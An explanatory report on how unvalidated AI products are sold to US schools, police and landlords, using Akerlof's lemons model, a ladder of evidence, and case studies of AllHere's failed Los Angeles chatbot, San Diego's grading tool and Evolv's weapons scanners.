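# How unvalidated AI is sold to schools, police and landlords, and what can check it

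## How AI is sold to schools, police and landlords, and why buyers struggle to judge it

Schools, police forces and landlords in the United States buy many products sold as artificial intelligence. A school may install weapon scanners at its entrance or give its pupils a chatbot. A police force may lease cameras that read licence plates, microphones that pick up gunfire, or software that drafts officers' reports. A landlord may buy a score meant to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. Many of these products go on sale before anyone outside the company has measured how well they work. In its report *Selling Surveillance*, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy advocacy group, found police departments spending tens of millions of dollars on one tool with no outside check of the sales claims.

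Each purchase involves three parties. The vendor is the company that sells the product, whether or not it built the underlying model. The intermediary is the organisation, such as a school district, police force or landlord, that buys the product and uses it on other people. The affected person is the pupil, suspect or tenant who is subject to the product's errors but did not choose it.

The vendor, the intermediary and the affected person can all gain when a product works. When it fails, the vendor usually keeps its fee, the intermediary loses some staff time and perhaps a lawsuit, and the affected person can lose much more. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) describes the case of Brandon Upchurch in Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024. A camera from Flock Safety, the most prominent US vendor of licence plate readers, misread the plate on his pickup truck and flagged the truck as stolen.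 Officers set a police dog on him and arrested him. The charges came to nothing, but Upchurch lost his job, sold the truck and lost his home to eviction. A federal judge approved a settlement of $35,000. Because the camera made the error and the officers used the force, the vendor and the police could each blame the other.

Landlords often use a rental applicant's own application fee to buy the screening report on that applicant, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Snapshot* on tenant background checks.

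### Why errors stay hidden after purchase

A school that buys a weapons detector may not know after a year whether it works well, because pupils rarely bring in weapons. If one pupil a year brings in a weapon, the school's detector could miss half of all weapons and still have an even chance of ending the year without a miss. If it does miss the weapon, the school finds out only if the pupil shows or uses it.

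Officers who answer a gunshot alert and find an empty street cannot tell whether they missed the shooter or the microphones picked up a firework. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, has advertised 97% accuracy. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project points out that the company counts an alert as correct unless the police report otherwise. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 alerts are false and officers report one in ten of those. The company would then count only 30 errors and could advertise 97% accuracy when the true figure is 70%.

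Other errors are never traced back to the product, because the people with the strongest motive to find them have the least access to it. A tenant whom a landlord turns down may not learn that a score played a part. A defendant may know that software produced some of the evidence but be unable to examine it. Stanley and Yu (2026) write in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that police and prosecutors have tried to avoid their duty to disclose such material by calling it a trade secret or by arguing that a company holds it, not the government.

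Buyers can sometimes check cheaply whether a product works. PredPol, a product that forecast where crime would occur, made 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and a later study compared them with reported crimes. Fewer than 0.5% matched. Nobody compared the forecasts with an experienced sergeant's guesses, so the figure alone does not prove they were worse, but it is far below what the sales pitch promised. The study needed only the predictions and the town's crime reports, but most tests cost more. The United States has about 18,000 state and local police departments, and one that pays for a proper test bears the whole cost while all the others share the result, so each has reason to wait for another to pay.

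### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an article about used cars, gave economists their standard account of markets in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. When Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) judged the article probably the most important single contribution in its field.

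Suppose half the AI products on the market are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth nothing. A sensible buyer who cannot tell them apart pays at most 50, the average value. A sound product costs 60 to supply, so its vendor would lose at least 10 on each sale and leaves the market. Only worthless products remain, and a buyer who understands this pays nothing. Yet selling the sound product at any price between 60 and 100 would have left both vendor and buyer better off.

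In Akerlof's own model, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse every price and no car is sold, though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the harm from dishonesty goes beyond the money that cheated buyers lose, because dishonest sellers also drive honest ones out of business.

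The market for police and school technology has not collapsed, and vendors sell billions of dollars' worth of surveillance equipment a year. This is probably because two of Akerlof's assumptions do not hold there, that buyers know roughly how many products are lemons and that they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A police chief who believes that nine products in ten work will pay up to 90 in the example above. Sound and worthless products both sell at that price, and the worthless ones earn more because they cost less to make. If the errors then harm suspects, the chief has little reason to revise the belief. Worthless products can therefore keep selling, and a vendor who spends money on careful testing gets no higher price than one who does not.

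*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports an experiment that set up a small lemons market for 330 online participants. Over 30 rounds, each participant judged whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether a lender should approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%, and the researchers put three, six or nine lemons among the ten. Participants with no information about the systems used them too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were many, and they learned only slowly from their results. They had their own earnings at stake and got instant feedback after every round, which are better conditions for learning than most public buyers have.

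### References, certificates and warranties

Vendors whose products work well can try to stand out by signaling quality. A signal helps only if it is harder or more expensive for bad vendors to send than for good ones.

References from existing customers are the easiest evidence for a buyer to get, but also the weakest. The vendor picks the customers, and an official who has spent public money on a product has a reason to speak well of it. Amazon gave police departments free Ring doorbell cameras while officers praised the product in public. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a survey of 40 agencies in eight states found that most either credited Ring with no arrests or could not say whether it helped.

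A certificate from a testing body is harder to get, but its value depends on how many bad products also hold one. Erlei and colleagues also tested this by showing some participants an accuracy score for each system. A third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. With six lemons among the ten systems, six systems scored high and four of those were good, so a high-scoring system had a two-in-three chance of being good. With nine lemons, four systems scored high and only one was good. Participants who saw the scores avoided most lemons and earned clearly more in the markets with three or six lemons, but the gain was smaller with nine.

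Certificates also fail when the laboratory is too close to the vendor. Stanley (2024), in *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*, describes how Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, publicised favourable results from a university laboratory. The BBC and IPVM, an outlet that tests security equipment, then reported that the laboratory had helped Evolv hide unfavourable results.

Warranties, which are contractual promises about how a product will perform, ought to work best. Akerlof noted that a guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. If every vendor in the example had to promise a full refund for a product that failed, vendors with worthless products would lose the whole sale, while those with sound products would lose nothing. But the buyer has to prove the failure, and the errors are hard to see. A contract may promise only that the software will run, not that its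 results will be correct. A young company may go out of business before it can pay. A refund also would not compensate a pupil whom a guard searched by mistake, because the money goes to the school district.

Akerlof also listed brand names as a remedy, since a disappointed customer can punish a brand by not buying again. Subscriptions weaken that threat. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, reported in an investor presentation that 95% of its customers were on subscription plans, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Police departments that store years of video with one company cannot easily leave.

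### The case for refusing products that nobody may test

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, concludes that a city council should not adopt a technology that no disinterested party has tested. If the product does not work, the council need not consider the harder questions about privacy and police power. His main example is Flock, which refused to let IPVM obtain one of its plate readers, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors. Flock still advertised its technology as "best-in-class". In June 2026 Stanley and Yu reported that Flock had still been able to keep IPVM from getting one. Testers can buy ordinary cameras in a shop, but Flock's cameras work only through its own cloud service, so the company decides who gets to use them.

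Economic theory supports the rule up to a point. If a vendor can prove quality at no cost, every vendor except the worst should want to, and buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. Erlei and colleagues review the evidence and find that this often works badly in practice, because sellers publish the favourable facts, delay the others, or make the information too complicated to understand.

A vendor could have innocent reasons to refuse. Detailed test results might help people evade the device. A vendor might also distrust IPVM in particular, and the critics are a small, connected group. IPVM's head of government research reviewed *Selling Surveillance* before publication, and IPVM co-produced EFF's *Selling Safety* (2026), a guide that helps journalists question police technology vendors. That distrust would justify choosing a different tester, such as a government laboratory, but not refusing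 all testing.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about a product comes in grades, and a buyer can place any claim on a ladder from the weakest to the strongest.

1. A vendor's claim is a statement in an advertisement or a sales meeting with no method that a buyer could inspect. Flock credited its cameras with a 43% fall in crime in Dayton, Ohio. The fall came before the city had installed them.
2. A vendor's own test has a method, but the vendor chooses the data and the measure, and decides whether to publish. Flock's boast that it solves 10% of reported crime in the United States rests on such a study. Its own research consultant later said he "would have done things much differently".
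3. An independent laboratory test puts rival products through the same task on data that the vendors did not pick. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, does this for face recognition. The vendor SAFR advertised accuracy above 99% and good results at difficult angles; NIST measured 14% on photographs taken in profile.
4. A field trial tests the product where the buyer will use it, and needs something to compare it with. Knightscope, which makes security robots, cites a city in California where crime reports fell from 48 to 26 in a year. With numbers that small, and no similar place without a robot, nobody can separate the robot's effect from an ordinary good year.
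5. Monitoring in use means that the buyer goes on counting errors for as long as the product runs, including the cases it missed. It has to count them actively. ShotSpotter's 97% shows what happens when silence counts as success.

The ladder describes where a test takes place, but a buyer also has to ask who ran it. An independent evaluation is designed, run and reported by someone the vendor neither pays nor controls. A field trial can fail that condition as easily as a laboratory test. Validation is evidence that a product does what the vendor claims, on the kind of people and in the conditions where the buyer will use it. It normally requires tests on the top two rungs.

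Vendors often present evidence from one level of testing or one task as if it settled another. Clearview AI, whose software searches for a face among billions of photographs from the web, has cited NIST data for the claim that it is more than 99% accurate. The figure comes from a much easier task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Software that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons would almost never fail with a single pair, but searching a billion photographs at the same setting would return about a thousand wrong faces.

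American law requires less evidence for these products than for some others. The Federal Trade Commission treats an advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, but for claims about health and safety it requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argues that surveillance vendors should meet the stricter standard because their errors can also kill people. The group's report collects the worst examples it could find and does not estimate how common they are, so the share of lemons in this market, which Akerlof's argument depends on, remains unknown.

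### How vendors reach buyers

Most sales begin well before anyone asks for evidence of this kind. The usual methods are these:

- Free trials put a product into daily use early, and EFF notes that in many places a trial needs no approval from anyone outside the police department.
- Free extensions keep it there, as in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, where the police went on using ShotSpotter without paying after the city cut its $400,000 contract.
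- Bundles combine several products at a price that salespeople warn will soon rise, and SoundThinking told investors that selling this way makes customer relationships "even stickier".
- Grants cover the first bill, as in Sumner, Washington, where $50,000 paid for a year of Flock cameras and left the city with fees of about $39,000 a year.
- Reference customers vouch for the product to their neighbours, and the vendor chooses which customers a buyer hears from.
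- Consultants advise buyers while working with sellers: Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police forces, is Flock's partner in a programme that helps departments apply for grants.
- Trade shows, such as the police chiefs' technology conference, let vendors demonstrate products in conditions that they control.
- Early-warning services tell vendors which public bodies are about to buy; Khan (2026), in *The State of Government AI Adoption in 2026*, writing for one such service, Civic IQ, advertises signals 6 to 18 months before formal procurement and a chance to shape the call for bids before officials write it.

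Sellers in other industries use most of these practices too, and none is improper in itself, but the practices tend to settle the choice of product before the formal comparison starts.

### The vendors' side

Vendors can fairly object that a strict demand for evidence would keep good products off the market along with bad ones. A new company has to sell something before it can pay for a large trial. In the example above, a sound product costs 60 to supply and is worth 100, so nobody would supply it if testing added 45 to the cost of each sale. Larger companies could spread the cost of testing over more customers. Stanley and Yu already worry that contacts in police departments give Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions a major advantage over newer competitors, and a costly testing rule could widen it.

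Some products are also hard to test except in use. A laboratory can't reproduce the echoes of a particular street or the way one city's dispatchers will handle an alert. The first buyers of such a product therefore produce the evidence that later buyers need.

Waiting for evidence may also do harm. The ACLU has called for a moratorium on new programmes that send a drone to an emergency call ahead of the officers, until more is known about the existing ones. An editorial in Police Magazine, a trade publication, replied that departments such as the one in Chula Vista, California, have been open about their results, and that the drones have probably saved lives. In Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, police and drone companies add that the drones arrive faster than officers and that one person can fly several at once. These are interested parties, and neither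 article counts the lives saved or the cases in which a faster arrival mattered. If they are right, though, a city that waits two years for a study may lose lives that drones would have saved.

Buyers can also lose out by being too cautious. In one version of their experiment, Erlei and colleagues told participants everything about the systems on offer. Participants avoided the low-quality systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and earned around 20% less than they could have.

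These arguments support buying a product early under certain terms. A buyer can agree to a pilot, a limited trial before full purchase, and decide beforehand what to measure and what result would end the trial. The arguments don't justify publishing an accuracy figure that no test supports, and a vendor who argues that only real use can test a product is admitting that it hasn't been tested yet. Mistakes in a pilot still affect pupils, suspects and tenants who never agreed to take part, so its terms need to cover what they are owed when the product gets them wrong.

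## AllHere's chatbot for the Los Angeles schools

In June 2023 the board of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest school system in the United States, approved a contract of about $6 million with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build a chatbot called Ed. It would answer questions from pupils and parents about things like grades and upcoming tests. The district launched Ed in March 2024 and switched it off within months, after paying about $3 million. AllHere went bankrupt, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. The district had used competitive bidding and a board vote to make the purchase, and neither caught the problem.

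### From Miami to Los Angeles

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former middle school maths teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product sent text messages to families, for instance when a pupil missed school. The messages were individual, but the system fell well short of what people usually mean by artificial intelligence, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*, which carries the Los Angeles Times's reporting.

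In October 2022 the school board of Miami-Dade County, Florida, awarded AllHere a three-year contract worth just under $1.9 million. AllHere collected about $1.6 million of that before collapsing, according to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. Alberto Carvalho had run the Miami-Dade schools for 14 years before he became superintendent in Los Angeles in February 2022. Bidding for the contract reportedly began while he was still in charge in Miami-Dade. He has said he had nothing to do with the award.

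Debra Kerr, a consultant who sells education products to school districts, had known Carvalho since at least 2010 and was promoting AllHere in Florida in 2022. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation Kerr sent for an hour-long "AllHere Meeting" at the Los Angeles district's headquarters on 18 January 2023, five months before the board voted. She invited Smith-Griffin and district staff. Every staff member named in the article worked in communications, marketing, partnerships or fundraising. Nobody has confirmed that the meeting took place.

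Carvalho has said he played no part in choosing AllHere and that it won through the legally required bidding process. Two other companies bid, and under the district's rules a panel would have scored the proposals. The bids are not public. The 74, the education news site that first reported AllHere's troubles, asked for them in September 2024. Seventeen months later, a district paralegal wrote to ask whether the site still wanted them.

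Carvalho presented Ed on 20 March 2024 at an event that the governor of California and the mayor of Los Angeles attended. He said 55,000 pupils in 101 schools would have it immediately, and the whole district was to follow by the autumn. But only a few schools tried it, each with a sample of pupils and parents. In June AllHere furloughed most of its staff, Smith-Griffin left the company, and the district took Ed offline. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August.

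### Why the district bought it

Kerr's son Richard, who worked for AllHere, told Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*, that he had pitched the deal to Los Angeles school leaders and that his mother "had a lot to do with it". Another of Kerr's employers had already sold to a district Carvalho ran. PESP (2026), an advocacy group critical of private equity, reports that Miami-Dade began buying from the software company Age of Learning in 2016, when Carvalho ran the district and Kerr was the company's head of sales. Los Angeles began buying from it in 2023, after he had moved there. This may be innocent, since a superintendent who was happy with a supplier in one district has good reason to use it in the next. But these dealings gave AllHere a way to reach senior staff that its rivals may not have had.

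Kerr also stood to earn money from the sale. At a bankruptcy hearing in September 2024, she said AllHere owed her $630,000 for helping to close the Los Angeles deal, which made her its largest creditor. Toby Jackson, the company's former chief technology officer, said he had no invoices to support the debt. Someone in the industry told the Los Angeles Times that a 10% commission would be normal for a person with her connections. That would be about $620,000 on the full contract, close to her claim, or about $300,000 on what the district actually paid. Her agreement with AllHere is not public, so the basis of the claim is uncertain. If it was based on the full price, she would have earned the same amount whether or not the chatbot worked. The 74 asked the district for any conflict-of-interest forms connected with the contract but had received none by March 2026.

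AllHere's reputation rested partly on the customers it claimed. In spring 2021 Smith-Griffin told investors that the company had earned about $3.7 million the year before and that its customers included the New York City and Atlanta school systems, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*. Prosecutors allege that revenue was about $11,000 and that neither city had a contract. It is not known whether AllHere gave Los Angeles the same list, but the claims may have reached the district indirectly. A senior district official later defended the choice of AllHere by saying that others had been fooled too and pointing to favourable press coverage of the company and its founder. Investors had apparently trusted the customer list, and journalists wrote about a company with $12 million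 of investors' money behind it, so a buyer who relied on the coverage was relying on claims that nobody had checked.

The contract also gave the district a reason to want Ed to look successful, because AllHere and the district planned to sell the chatbot to other school systems and share the profits. As both AllHere's biggest customer and its sales partner, Los Angeles was poorly placed to give a neutral reference. But of the ten districts with active contracts when AllHere went bankrupt, only Weehawken, New Jersey, wanted the chatbot built for Los Angeles.

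After the launch it became harder for the district to back out. "We know it will succeed," Carvalho told parents and pupils on stage, as quoted in The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. He toured education conferences with Smith-Griffin that spring, and in April he told one audience that Ed was "going to fall in love with you". After AllHere furloughed its staff in June, a district spokesperson said that Ed belonged to Los Angeles Unified and that several businesses were interested in buying AllHere. In July Education Week (2024) still described the shutdown as temporary. The district refused to say how many people had used the chatbot. Nobody has shown that the publicity delayed the shutdown, which came within weeks of the furloughs. The publicity probably mattered more in the spring, when an AllHere engineer was warning the district about Ed while its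 superintendent was promoting it.

### The whistleblower

The engineer was Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. His account appears in *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024).

A chatbot like Ed sends text, called a prompt, to a language model run by another company, which receives everything in the prompt. Whiteley said Ed put pupils' personal details into every prompt, even when they were irrelevant to the question. He gave The 74 source code showing that prompts went to a Microsoft AI service. In reply to the word "Hello", the chatbot listed the pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley said that seven in eight requests went to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia, and that outside companies kept logs of the data.

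The contract required Ed to discourage families from typing in personal details. That would not have helped because, according to Whiteley, the software added the details itself, and neither pupils nor parents could see it happen.

Whiteley had just lost his job, which could have biased his account, and no one has published an independent audit of Ed. But the source code supports his central claim, and the district could have tested the rest by checking what the chatbot sent out. A district official said in *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that such conduct would break the contract. In its own statement, the district said only that AllHere could not store pupil data outside the United States without written consent, which does not settle whether AllHere could process the data abroad. There is no public evidence that anyone misused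 the data. The district also said it had found no link between Ed and a separate theft of pupil records from a supplier's account at the cloud storage company Snowflake.

Whiteley said he had warned district officials, the district's independent inspector general and state education officials, and none replied. After his account became public, the district said it took the concerns seriously. The state education department said it did not directly oversee AI programs in schools. The inspector general's office opened an investigation around July 2024, but its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts and expected it to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore found no published results from it 19 months later.

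### Who has been charged

Smith-Griffin is the only person known to face charges. In November 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she obtained nearly $10 million from investors by lying about AllHere's revenue, customers and cash, and spent some of it on her wedding and a down payment on a house. She pleaded not guilty that December. The court postponed hearings three times in 2025 so that the two sides could discuss a possible resolution, and as of March 2026 the case file showed no activity after September 2025. The charges concern what she told investors, not the sale to Los Angeles or how well Ed worked.

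On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in Los Angeles and Kerr's home in Florida. The warrants are sealed. People with knowledge of the case told the Los Angeles Times that the searches were connected to the chatbot contract and that the investigation was focused on Carvalho, not the district. The school board put him on paid leave two days later. In March he denied wrongdoing through his lawyers, who said prosecutors had presented no evidence that he had broken federal law.

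Carvalho resigned on 21 June. Neither he nor Kerr had been charged with anything at that point (Blume, 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*), and no charge against either has come to light since. Days after he resigned, the Los Angeles Times reported on a confidential letter in which the board had told him it might have grounds to dismiss him. According to a summary of that report, *LAUSD Board Threatened to Fire Carvalho Before He Resigned* (2026), the board alleged that he had failed to disclose financial benefits, including a 2023 trip to the White House that AllHere allegedly paid for. His representative said there were mitigating factors and that none of the conduct would have justified dismissal. Letters released in August confirmed that the board had planned to vote on firing him for cause (Dale and Yu, 2026, *Newly-released letters show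 LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned*).

Lawyers disagree about what the searches mean. One former federal prosecutor told the Los Angeles Times that agents would not raid a superintendent's home without a plan to go further. A defence lawyer cautioned that the Trump administration, which Carvalho had criticised over immigration, was quick to order raids. The case against Smith-Griffin predates that administration, however. In an earlier case, the FBI investigated how the district had awarded contracts for its plan, announced in 2013, to give every pupil an iPad, but brought no charges, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026) in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*.

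In September 2026 the district blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). LA Local's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) ties the ban to a new policy on screen time rather than to Ed.

### The checks that could have stopped it

Due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a product and its vendor before signing, could have exposed most of AllHere's problems by June 2023. Other checks would have worked only later.

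A buyer should first have looked at AllHere's finances. The contract was worth about $1.2 million a year, and AllHere's total revenue in 2023 was $2.4 million. A buyer who knew this would have seen that the company needed the contract to survive. When AllHere went bankrupt, it had $18,000 in savings. But asking Smith-Griffin for accounts might not have been enough. Prosecutors allege that she sent investors false financial documents from an email account she had set up in the name of the company's outside consultant. The investors and an outside accountant found the discrepancy by accident. A district would have needed to get the figures directly from AllHere's bank or accountant, and should have asked for them again before each large payment.

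Calling references would have been even easier. If AllHere had named New York or Atlanta as a customer, one phone call to either in spring 2023 could have ended the sale. A call to Miami-Dade would have been less useful, though it was a real customer. An administrator there later said that its AllHere chatbot was working, with more than 3,000 users, until the company folded. But in early 2023 Miami-Dade could have vouched for little more than text messages, which were no evidence that AllHere could build a chatbot that had to draw on several databases of pupil records.

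A buyer can do better by asking for the full customer list and choosing whom to call. Prosecutors allege that AllHere never had more than 31 customers, less than a third of the number Smith-Griffin had given investors by early 2021 (Keierleber, 2024, *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*). When the company collapsed, only three of those customers had brought in more than $100,000.

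AllHere could not have demonstrated Ed before the vote, because Ed did not exist yet. Whiteley said it was unlike anything the company had built. If the district had asked for a demonstration, it would at least have learned that it was paying a text-messaging company to develop something new. Watching the chatbot answer questions on a stage would not have revealed the privacy problem. "The product worked, right, but it worked by cheating," Whiteley said. Once there was a prototype, the district's engineers could have run it on invented pupil records and read every prompt it sent. If Whiteley is right, they would have found the problem within a day, before any real pupil's data was involved.

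The district planned a staged rollout, but it began with publicity and a first stage of 55,000 pupils. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology at George Washington University, recommends testing a tool with a smaller group, asking its users what they think, and taking public comment before any wider release. A trial with a few hundred pupils before the launch could have shown whether families used Ed and how often it gave wrong answers. The actual rollout was much smaller than planned, which probably limited how much pupil data passed through the system, but the district had already staked its reputation on the product.

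Payment on acceptance means the buyer pays for each part of the work only after confirming that it does what the contract promised. Los Angeles paid about half the price in the first year of a five-year contract. The district says it received specific services and products for the money and was not financially harmed, though Keierleber and Moore found this hard to verify. Jackson told the bankruptcy court that AllHere had not "held up our part of the bargain" and could not collect the remaining $2.88 million, nearly half the contract price. Miami-Dade, whose product worked until the company failed, had only the last payment of about $200,000 left to withhold.

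Stricter payment terms might also have made AllHere collapse sooner. Richard Kerr blamed the collapse partly on investors who would not wait for the Los Angeles money. Such terms could make an honest young company fail the same way, and they only limit the loss. Checking AllHere's finances and calling its customers could have prevented the loss, and neither requires any knowledge of AI.

### San Diego's grading tool

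The Los Angeles board at least knew it was buying AI. In San Diego, California's second-largest district, board members reportedly did not.

In summer 2023 the San Diego district bought a tool that suggests grades for pupils' writing, as part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The board approved the contract unanimously and without discussion, together with more than 70 other items. The tool became news a year later, when Jen Roberts, a teacher at Point Loma High School, told the news site CalMatters that it saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave pupils the wrong grade. Two board members then told Voice of San Diego that they hadn't known the district had signed a contract involving AI. The outlet reported that apparently nobody on the board had known.

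The San Diego tool may well be the better product. Its supplier is an established publisher, at least one teacher found it useful, and teachers can overrule the grades it suggests. A check on the vendor's finances would probably have turned up nothing. The important check was to compare the tool's grades with teachers' own on a few hundred essays, and the board could not have asked for that without knowing about the tool. Bundling, a common sales method in this market, can hide a product from the people who approve it, even if nobody intends that.

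The district promised to tell board members more about such contracts. They may still not hear about some AI, because a vendor can add it to a product the district already owns. Alix Gallagher of Policy Analysis for California Education, a research centre at Stanford, told The Markup that district staff will have to ask about software updates as well as new purchases. She thinks it is "close to impossible" for schools to keep up, especially in small districts with no staff to spare, and wants state officials or trusted nonprofits to judge which tools are reliable.

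## Weapons detectors sold to schools by Evolv and ZeroEyes

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a finished product that schools can try at their own entrances, whereas AllHere had no chatbot to show when it won its Los Angeles contract. Evolv's walk-through scanner, Evolv Express, checks people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals for concealed weapons, and the company advertises it as powered by artificial intelligence. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv over that advertising. According to the FTC, more than 800 schools in 40 states were using the scanner by then, and school systems made up half of the company's business.

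### How the scanner works

A pupil walks through the scanner without stopping. It produces low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and software uses them to estimate the size, shape and composition of whatever the pupil is carrying. If an object looks enough like a weapon, the scanner raises an alarm and shows the guard where it is on the pupil's body. A traditional metal detector only beeps, so people have to empty their pockets first.

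The operator chooses how sensitive the scanner is. On a low setting it doesn't flag most laptops but misses some small knives, and raising the sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more laptops. A claim about detection therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

In 2021 Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", as the BBC reported. The company said visitors would not have to stop, take off their coats or empty their pockets. It also said a scanner could handle up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a metal detector, and would cut labour costs by 70%. The EFF puts a typical contract at tens of thousands of dollars a year, five times the cost of traditional metal detectors.

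### What the FTC alleged

The FTC alleged that Evolv's Express scanners had missed weapons in schools several times while stopping pupils for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a pupil in New York State was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through one of the scanners. "It truly, truly does not find knives," the then superintendent of schools in Utica, New York, told the BBC. After the stabbing, officials raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Gizmodo, citing the court filing, reports that scanners also missed an off-duty police officer's gun and raised an alarm over a pupil's lunchbox.

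In 2023 Evolv offered schools a more sensitive setting on its Express scanner to catch more knives. It warned them that the scanner would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that they might need more staff. It also advised them to install conveyor belts so that laptops could go around the scanner. The FTC objected that this made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to improve on. The FTC also called the label "weapons detection" "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal objects.

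Evolv disputed the allegations, saying in Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* that the agency had challenged only how the company described its scanner in past marketing, not the scanner's "core efficacy". Both charges concerned advertising, but Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanner, Express, did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false alarms reached 50% at the settings that detected them better. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

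### The tests Evolv cited

The second charge concerned the university laboratory whose favourable results Evolv had publicised. Evolv had called the laboratory "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the laboratory to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the laboratory's conferences.

Evolv made a similar claim in Britain, in a press release of 20 February 2024. It named the National Protective Security Authority, a UK government body, among the testers who had found Express highly effective at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC found that the authority does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then changed the wording to say that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, denied validating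 it, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. A school district could have discovered the first error by writing to the authority.

### The New York subway trial

New York City tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations from July 2024 under Mayor Eric Adams, who had promoted Evolv since taking office. Police reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans over 30 days, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They found 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News. If every knife set off an alarm, 12 of 130 alarms, or about 9%, were for a real weapon.

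The four-sentence police statement left out how many officers the scanners needed, how long each screening took and how many riders refused. The trial also could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers had no reason to search riders who set off no alarm, and a month is too short to measure rare failures.

### Why most alarms are false

When almost nobody carries a weapon, nearly all the alarms from a scanner with a 4% false alarm rate are false. Suppose 10,000 people enter a building, one of them has a weapon, and the scanner never misses. It flags the person with the weapon and 4% of the other 9,999 people, which is about 400. So about 400 of the 401 alarms (99.75%) are false, even though the scanner flags only 4% of harmless people. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

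Schools find weapons more often than this if small knives count, but they can also have far more false alarms. Over seven months in Dorchester County, Maryland, Evolv's scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans (23%), and staff confirmed 123 weapons, or one for every 272 alerts. The figures come from public records that Cera and Koppelman obtained for Hunterbrook Media and reported in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund held Evolv shares when the article came out, so it stood to gain from good news about the company. That makes these unflattering counts easier to trust than the article's general tone.

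A member of staff has to deal with every alarm. The table below assumes a school of 1,000 pupils who all arrive within 20 minutes, with each search taking one minute.

| False alarm rate | Searches each morning | Staff time | Searchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, about the New York figure | 40 | 40 minutes | 2 |
| 23%, about the Dorchester figure | 230 | 3 hours 50 minutes | 12 |
| 50%, the FTC's figure after the stabbing | 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 |

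A school without enough staff to do the searches has to let queues grow, search less carefully or lower the scanners' sensitivity. A parent at a Utah high school told KSL that the scanners had sometimes made her children late to class.

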